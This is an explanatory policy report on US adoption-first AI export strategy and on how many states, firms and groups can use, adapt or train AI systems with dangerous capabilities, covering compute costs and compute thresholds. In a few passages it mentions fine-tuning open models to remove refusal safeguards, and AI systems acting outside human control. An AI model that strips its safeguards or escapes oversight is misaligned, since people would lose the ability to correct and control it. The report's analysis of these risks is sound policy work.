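# Adoption-first AI diffusion and the number of actors able to reach dangerous capabilities

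## What is adoption-first AI strategy, and why does the number of capable actors matter to it?

An adoption-first strategy is a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) that puts worldwide use of the country's chips, data centers and models ahead of holding the largest possible lead in capability. The United States has leaned toward such a strategy since 2025, when its government began promoting sales of American AI abroad to win a competition with China. A government with a frontier-first strategy instead seeks the longest possible lead at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and restricts exports that would help others catch up.

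The choice affects safety as well as trade. Some AI systems have, or may soon have, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a system acting outside human control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited this risk as a reason for restricting chip exports in January 2025, stating that better models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, an export drive that spreads AI might also increase the number of states, firms and groups able to do great damage.

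### From chips to weights

Large AI models need specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its answers. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that models of the GPT-4 generation took about 10^25 FLOP to train and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times larger.

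The adjusted numbers, called the model's weights, are the valuable product of training. Running the finished model to answer a question, which engineers call inference, takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although serving millions of customers still takes many chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall the copies. Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to change what it does. Fine-tuning can teach a model hospital vocabulary, but it can also make the model less likely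 to refuse harmful requests.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

In *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2024), Sam Winter-Levy sorted the American debate into three strategies after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics. Supporters of control would keep the most advanced chips and weights within a small group of close allies. Supporters of diffusion would spread American AI as fast as possible. Supporters of leverage would sell it in exchange for commitments on security or foreign policy. Control is close to what this report calls frontier-first, and diffusion is close to adoption-first. Winter-Levy calls the groupings crude, and some people do mix them, wanting controls on chips but none on software.

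David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, measured the success of an adoption-first strategy by market share. If American companies hold 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won", he said in Pittsburgh, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He said that if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei holds 80 percent, something has gone very wrong. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that he also said advanced chips must still not reach adversaries, so even the leading advocate of market share accepted some controls.

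Market share matters in this argument because early sales are hard to undo. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites CUDA, the software that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, ties to its hardware. Developers learn CUDA and write programs for it, the programs attract more developers, and a rival with an equally good chip still has to persuade them all to start again. A country whose ministries and banks run on American chips and cloud services would find it hard to switch for the same reason. Its engineers would also work to American technical standards. Some advocates add that the models carry political values, so users of Chinese systems would absorb Chinese positions on Taiwan or human rights.

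Advocates also think that if the United States refuses to sell, buyers will turn to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error", as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Winter-Levy gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which, facing limits on American chips, expanded joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and put $400 million into Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup. He also reports the view that American controls on commercial satellites helped foreign competitors grow. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan applied the same reasoning to sales in China, arguing that selling American chips there takes revenue from Huawei and slows its development, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

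If Chinese suppliers would fill every gap left by American restraint, as this argument assumes, that restraint would barely change how many countries obtain AI and would mainly affect whose AI they obtain. If Chinese suppliers cannot fill every gap, American exports do increase the number of countries with AI. Winter-Levy judged in 2024 that China could not make enough leading chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many, though he warned that this might not last.

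Some buyers may also resist lock-in. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the American offer as tying partners into dependent technology systems, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more governments want control over how AI is built and run within their borders. A buyer that resents dependence has a reason to look for model weights it can keep and chips it can own. Selling to such buyers on terms they like may therefore mean giving up some of the control that made the sale look safe.

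The frontier-first case starts from the possibility of sudden change. Its best-known statement is a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Winter-Levy's summary, Aschenbrenner argues that AI might within a few years enormously speed up science and economic growth, design new biological weapons and produce powerful hacking tools. The first country to build such AI would then hold a decisive advantage, and even a short lead would justify large sacrifices.

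On this view, a data center in an only partly friendly country is a liability. The host has physical access to the machines and could steal weights or training methods. Saudi agents took information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015 without such access. A host could also seize the data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Aschenbrenner asks whether the United States wants such infrastructure "controlled by some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". The risk of seizure is conjecture and depends on AI becoming as valuable as he expects, while theft is a risk as soon as a model is worth stealing.

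Winter-Levy reports a further argument for control, based on the number of developers. American companies lead in algorithms and hold most of the world's compute, so in principle they or their regulators could slow down to deal with a safety problem when one appeared. Exporting large clusters of chips and advanced weights would weaken that position, because new developers might join the race. The United States and China already push each other to cut corners, and with three, four or more competitors, each would have still less room for testing and safeguards. Winter-Levy supports this argument with reasoning rather than measurements, and formal models of races can test whether it holds. The argument also assumes that buyers of American technology would become developers at the frontier, which needs its own evidence.

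Supporters of leverage try to get the benefits of selling while limiting these dangers. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed making chip licenses depend on security practices. A buyer might have to protect weights from theft, report AI incidents, check the identity of data center customers and register its chips. Others would ask for more, such as distance from Huawei or votes at the United Nations. A government has to know how badly the buyer needs its goods, because asking too little gives away a strategic technology and asking too much loses the customer. These bargains also take time. Microsoft complained about the wait for licenses to ship equipment for its partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei technology.

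### Why the pace of progress divides the camps

Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts people who expect sudden breakthroughs, as in the early nuclear age, with people who expect gradual improvement in which adaptation matters more than any single discovery. If breakthroughs are sudden, a year's lead could decide the contest, and sharing technology during that year would be reckless. If improvement is gradual, the lead disappears before it brings much advantage, and restrictions mainly reduce sales.

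The gradual forecast treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes the whole economy over decades. Winter-Levy cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that such technologies have shifted the balance of power slowly, by raising productivity across many industries. Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly shrank the market for British firms. Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* draws the same lesson, that countries gain most by using a technology quickly and widely, whether or not they invented it. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud services abroad.

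According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, people who put the frontier first also tend to assume that advances compound and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems often assume the reverse.

A technology that takes thirty years to spread through factories and hospitals can still give a small group a new means of attack in the year it appears. Ding and Dafoe's evidence concerns national power, which depends on millions of people learning to use a tool well, whereas an attack may need only a few. The historical record on electricity and machinery therefore supports the adoption-first view of competition more strongly than it supports any view of safety.

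### American policy since January 2025

The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy none. All other countries, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell into a middle tier with a cap for each country. CSIS calculates the cap at 49,901 H100-type chips in total through 2027. The H100 was then Nvidia's standard AI chip. Companies that met strict security conditions could buy well above the cap.

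The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, but did not restrict open-weight models. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI worldwide.

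Critics doubted that the middle tier would accept this. CSIS warned that excluded countries might build their own mid-level systems or turn to open models, where China was the most prolific contributor. Seven Republican senators made a similar point about cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. The administration had never enforced the rule, and it completed the formal repeal only in November 2026, in a new chip rule that also limits Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

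Trump's own approach took shape in Executive Order 14320 of July 23, 2025, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order made it policy to support worldwide deployment of American AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on systems from adversaries. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which combine five layers:

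- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for fields such as health care or farming

Federal loans, guarantees and insurance would back the chosen packages. The order kept existing export controls in force and named both frontier leadership and worldwide adoption as goals. "Adoption-first" therefore describes an emphasis, since no American government has given up the goal of leading at the frontier.

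The resulting American AI Exports Program opened for proposals on April 1, 2026, and had drawn 78 applications by July 6, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department named 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. By then the program's title used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the government's official name for AI since September 30, 2026. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that selected groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. They do not get a contract, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out, so the list shows what Washington wants to sell but is not evidence of any sales. On November 30 the department opened a second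 route for companies with a particular deal in hand, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

China also promotes the spread of AI at home and abroad. In August 2025 its State Council published an "AI Plus" plan that set targets for putting AI into most of the economy within a few years. Abroad, Chinese companies compete with fewer chips and more open models, and CSIS describes China as presenting itself, through DeepSeek and other developers, as the patron of open-source AI. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants to lead at the frontier or prefers to deploy existing technology and reproduce American advances once they appear. Either way, foreign users can get a copy of the weights from Chinese developers, which American cloud services don't provide.

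### Using, adapting and training

A capable actor is a state, firm or group that can use, adapt or train a system with a dangerous capability. An export can add to one of these three abilities without adding to the others. A user gives the system tasks, and if the system runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a task or cut the user off. An adapter holds the weights and can fine-tune them, including to remove safeguards. A trainer can build a new model from scratch, which requires large amounts of compute as well as data and skilled people.

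A recent agreement shows how the differences arise within a single sale. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out plans to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 would go to data centers in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 to QAI, the country's national AI company. The American operators could serve many new users while keeping their model weights to themselves. QAI would have its own compute, about twice the old rule's ordinary cap for a whole country even if the chips are no better than H100s. It could use that compute to run other companies' models, fine-tune open ones or attempt a large training run. The deal includes security and customer-checking requirements, but how far these would prevent QAI from fine-tuning open models or attempting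 a large training run depends on terms that the announcement does not give.

Evidence that exports increase the number of actors using AI is therefore not evidence that they increase the number able to train it, and a safeguard against diverted chips does little about a model that anyone can download. The question is how many more states, firms and groups an adoption-first strategy would enable to use, adapt or train AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and whether the additional ones would make a catastrophe more likely. It has to be answered separately for use, adaptation and training, and against a realistic alternative in which China or another supplier may sell what the United States withholds.

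## What does an actor need in order to reach a dangerous AI capability?

A state, firm or group can reach a dangerous capability in five ways. It can use a model on the developer's servers, run its own copy of an open-weight model, fine-tune that copy, train its own model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or train a new model from scratch. Using a model on the developer's servers takes little more than a payment card. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of data and a team that few organizations could assemble.

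### From a user account to a training run

The price of using a model that runs on its developer's servers has fallen quickly. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4's output, about as much text as seven or eight novels. According to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), it later sold GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many tests, for roughly a fifteenth as much, or about $8. The user needs no chips, data or engineers. The main obstacle is that the developer monitors use and can close accounts, as OpenAI did with several customers who were using its models for cyberattacks.

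Running an open-weight model removes that supervision but requires hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. The GPUs running the model need enough combined memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so about thirteen would be enough, plus a few more for working memory.

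Running many copies of a model at once is much harder than running one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that using a model at scale still takes specialized chips that most actors cannot afford. A small group could get good answers from one copy, but only a state or a large firm could run tens of thousands. The difference matters most for dangers that depend on volume, such as simultaneous attacks on many computer networks.

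Fine-tuning also requires a set of examples and someone who knows how to run the training, but it needs little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would then take about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 running at a third of its peak speed can do in less than an hour and a half. Training a GPT-4-generation model took about six million times as much compute.

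Further training can also make a model more capable. Developers now follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A firm with skilled engineers and enough chips could therefore make an open model more capable than it was at release. That takes much more compute and skill than the small job above, so adapters differ widely in what they can do.

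An actor can benefit from the work that went into a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. At $8 per million tokens, a billion tokens of those answers would cost $8,000. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook questions written by GPT-3.5, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) reports that they matched or beat rivals about twice their size. The actor still needs chips and engineers for its own training run, and it needs continued access to the stronger model, which the developer can cut off. How much rival companies have gained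 from distillation is disputed.

Training a model from scratch costs the most, but the actor then doesn't depend on anyone else's model. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

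Outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute involved. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Even so, 25,000 H100s at a third of peak speed would need about four and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, according to Kryś and colleagues. A developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and data. Epoch AI puts the data spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

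### Why leaders meet a danger first

The price of any given capability falls over time because chips do more work per dollar and better algorithms need less work. Training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute by a factor of 11. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of nearly 500.

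Pilz and colleagues put this into a simple model. A system's performance, p, depends on the money an actor invests in training compute, i:

p = a(h(i))

Here h is the number of operations the money buys, and a is the performance those operations produce. Both functions improve every year, so an actor can reach a given level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. An actor with a fixed budget also gets higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

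Suppose a capability, X, appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. A large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none of them can afford to train a model with X. As chips and algorithms improve, the large company becomes able to train one, then the mid-sized firm, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has models that neither of the others can match. If X is dangerous, the large company encounters it first and the others follow in order of budget, even if nobody has exported a chip or leaked a model.

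The example assumes that budgets stay the same, that everyone shares the same methods and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leading companies have doubled their spending on training compute about every two years and kept their best methods secret, which widens their lead. If a leader publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, its lead on that model disappears immediately. The lead also shrinks when further improvement stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a latecomer to that task is at almost no disadvantage.

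Leaders usually come first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools for biological design could become dangerous without a large training run. A leader may also fail to notice a capability in its own model. Some capabilities are discovered only after a model is widely available, which leaves the leader no head start in preparing for them.

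### How fast the cost of a capability falls

The length of the leader's head start depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this rate for language models. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, in which every member shares the same methods and data but uses a different amount of compute. This let them separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, using the equation

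capability = k × log(compute) + b

in which k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty is large, with estimates from the three families running from no improvement at all to a factor of 50.

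Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. With a sixfold gain each year and constant chip prices, it would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and under $0.5 million after three. If chips also doubled in performance per dollar every two years, as they did between 2006 and 2021, the cost after three years would be about $160,000.

Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about threefold and fourfold. Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI post is tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, counting only those that reached a given capability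 with less compute than any earlier model.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (lower estimates) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 60-fold (top of MIRI's range) | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

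The $460 in the last row is hard to believe, and a rate that fits two unusual years may not hold for the next three. In all the other rows, the projected cost in three years is low enough for a mid-sized company to afford.

The example is also probably too optimistic for the follower. It assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls as fast as the compute needed for a given average test score, and that efficiency gains are the same for small training runs as for large ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check the second assumption, but an experiment described by Epoch AI suggests that it is wrong. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of recent progress works this way, an actor whose run is 216 times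 smaller than the leader's would miss part of the gain.

The follower also needs the leader's methods and data. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data, which a newcomer would have to buy, copy or generate. The $100 million covers only the final training run. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a follower that can distill a leading model may pay less than the example implies.

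By the same arithmetic, a follower that can spend B on a capability that first cost C must wait log(C/B) / log(g) years, where g is the yearly gain. An actor with $1 million waits 2.6 years for a $100 million capability at a sixfold gain, 4.2 years at threefold and two years at tenfold. At the sixfold rate, giving that actor ten times as much compute shortens its wait by about 1.3 years. Exporting chips can therefore add capable actors, but publishing the weights of a model with the capability does so much faster, because it removes the wait for everyone at once.

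### Danger depends on what defenders have

A capability may be less dangerous by the time a follower reaches it three years after the leader. Suppose a new model can find a kind of software flaw that human experts tend to miss. While only the leader has the model, software companies can use it to find and fix these flaws in their own products. By the time criminals can train or download an equally good model, many of the flaws will be gone, provided that users have installed the fixes.

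Pilz and colleagues use "critical period" to mean the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Governments can use this time to test the model, share warnings and build defenses. The leader's newer models can help, since they are stronger than anything the followers have. This advantage is greatest against individuals and smaller against states and large companies, which can train models closer to the frontier.

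In some fields an attacker has a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a modest protein model, for which even a much better model may not easily find a cure. Vaccines and treatments also take time to test and manufacture, even when a computer proposes them quickly. For capabilities like these, a critical period of two or three years may not be enough, so governments would have more reason to prevent their spread.

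Better defenders may also offer little protection against a model that acts outside human control. If advanced models are hard to control, defenders can't safely rely on them. A careful leader might refuse to deploy such a model, but the access effect would still let less careful actors build one later.

### Small models, scattered chips and compute thresholds

Several governments have used training compute as a sign that a model may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules at 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's export rule used 10^26. Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers need less compute to train a capable model. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Since June 2026 Anthropic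 has recommended a threshold of 10^25. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees a similar weakness in limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, because they ignore what reinforcement learning adds.

Anthropic's disclosure worried some people who want international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user wrote that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they could not already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the largest ones. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods. His guess is an outsider's estimate, but it fits the pattern that the most capable models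 still need the most compute.

Models that need little compute to run are a separate problem. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. In November 2026, Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen series on his laptop. Puri also simulated campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images, and estimated that ten older data-center chips, available secondhand for a few thousand dollars, would have been enough for any of them.

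Puri acknowledges that developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out such campaigns successfully. The harms he studied, fraud and manipulation, also fall well short of mass casualties. His results are stronger evidence about regulation, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system took more compute than the harmful campaigns did. A compute threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also block a lot of legitimate business and research.

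Training across scattered chips is another possible way around a threshold. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company links several of its data centers, from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their chips with no one in charge. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centers. Newer methods cut the communication between chips by a factor of up to 500, so groups can train over ordinary internet connections. Startups have used these methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but the models were weaker than others of that size.

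Decentralized training still needs as much total compute as centralized training, and large companies can adopt any method that works well. Kryś and colleagues expect chip export controls to remain useful for this reason. Barnett worries more about decentralized training combined with better algorithms. As training a dangerous model takes less compute, a collection of small clusters could supply it, and each cluster might be too small for a government to monitor. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, but thinks control through compute would probably fail altogether if a single consumer GPU were enough. For now, better algorithms and the release of weights weaken compute thresholds more than decentralized training does.

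### What stays scarce

Skilled people remain a bottleneck for training, even for a government that has bought 50,000 chips. Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, and Pilz and colleagues stress that training on many thousands of chips at once is itself a difficult engineering task. Much of the necessary knowledge is secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023, and methods now spread largely when employees change jobs.

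AI may make a shortage of research staff less of a barrier. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, and Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less. An actor with access to a strong research model could use compute in place of some of the staff it lacks.

High-quality data is expensive for an actor that starts from nothing. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An actor can avoid much of this cost by distilling a strong model or using one with open weights, because that model has already learned from the data. This helps less with abilities the model lacks.

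Physical weapons require more than a good model. A cyberattack takes place in software, so an AI system with the right tools can carry out every step. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A 2026 laboratory trial found that help from mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage on a core set of biology tasks. Even when the knowledge is widely available, governments can restrict physical inputs through measures such as controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. State weapons programs already have laboratories and experienced staff, which most small groups lack. The number of groups able to make these weapons will therefore probably grow more slowly than the number able to run a capable model.

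## How many states, firms and groups can train or adapt such systems now?

In late 2026, about five firms can train models near the frontier, and at least nine others can train strong models that trail it. Thousands of firms and groups, and probably most governments, can adapt a model that someone else has trained. Since mid-2025, the number of firms training frontier models has held steady, while the number of actors adapting models has grown quickly.

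| Ability | Known actors | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Training near the frontier | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | United States |
| Training a strong but trailing model | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Nvidia, Mistral, Aramco | China (six), United States, France, Saudi Arabia |
| Adapting an existing model | Nobody has counted them | Almost anywhere |

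### Five firms at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Epoch, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI, has not yet made the same estimates for Chinese companies, but few firms anywhere could match the American ones. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

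The size of individual training runs points to the same five firms. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral in France and the state oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33, so the number of models can grow without an increase in the number of developers.

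The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had a model on Epoch's list with an estimate of at least a tenth of that, and Meta's was still in training. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, only just reached that level, but Epoch could not estimate the compute behind Google's newest models. The largest run outside the United States, for GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

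All five are private companies, and no government is known to train models at this scale itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of the compute in AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

### What the forecasts predicted

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimated how many models would exceed a given amount of training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected the total compute used for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, then divided that amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90 percent of training compute.

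One forecast, based on a thousand simulations, gave a median of 77 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 51 to 119. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median was 24, with a range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from spending on the largest training run and reached a similar figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

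Both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, which includes only models that meet at least one criterion, such as being widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025 but classed only 156 as notable. The database also leaves out models that companies never announce. These gaps matter little near the frontier, where new models attract attention, but much more for small models.

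Kumar and Manning's method gives an upper limit on the number of developers, which neither forecast counts directly. They estimated the share of all training compute that goes to the year's largest run. If one run takes half of the total, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5 percent, up to twenty can. The share was 46 percent in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and about 10 percent in 2024. Kumar and Manning therefore expected more developers to join the leaders and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Of these, only xAI has stayed near the frontier. Most of Inflection's staff had already left for Microsoft in 2024, and Mistral's models trail the leading ones.

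Another of their forecasts fits events better. They expected developers to release 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. They expected no upward trend because this threshold rises as the largest run grows. Five firms could reach that total by releasing about three models each.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for models trained with over 10^25 FLOP was on course when Epoch last published a full list. Their median was 45 models by the end of 2025, and Epoch had found 33 by the middle of that year. Nobody has published a comparable count for late 2026, but the forecasts for 10^26 now look too high. In the fall of 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would pass 10^27 by the end of 2026, although their range included zero. Anthropic has disclosed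 that most of its recent models fall below 10^26.

### Why compute is becoming a poor guide

Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan's December 4 article on measuring capabilities that the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations. backslashN quotes the article as adding, "In many cases they used considerably less." Anthropic's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

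A count of models above 10^26 would therefore miss most of the year's output from one of the leading developers. The disclosure also casts doubt on outside estimates. Epoch had put Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 and marked the figure as speculative. If stronger models from 2026 needed less, the true figure for Opus 4 may be lower. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the later Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s to train, but he cut his guess to 25,000 after the disclosure.

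Epoch often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, because most companies keep the figure secret. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 partly by this method. If that estimate is too high by the average factor, the true figure is near 7 × 10^24, which would take the model off the list. The method also assumes a stable relationship between compute and performance, but better training techniques keep changing that relationship.

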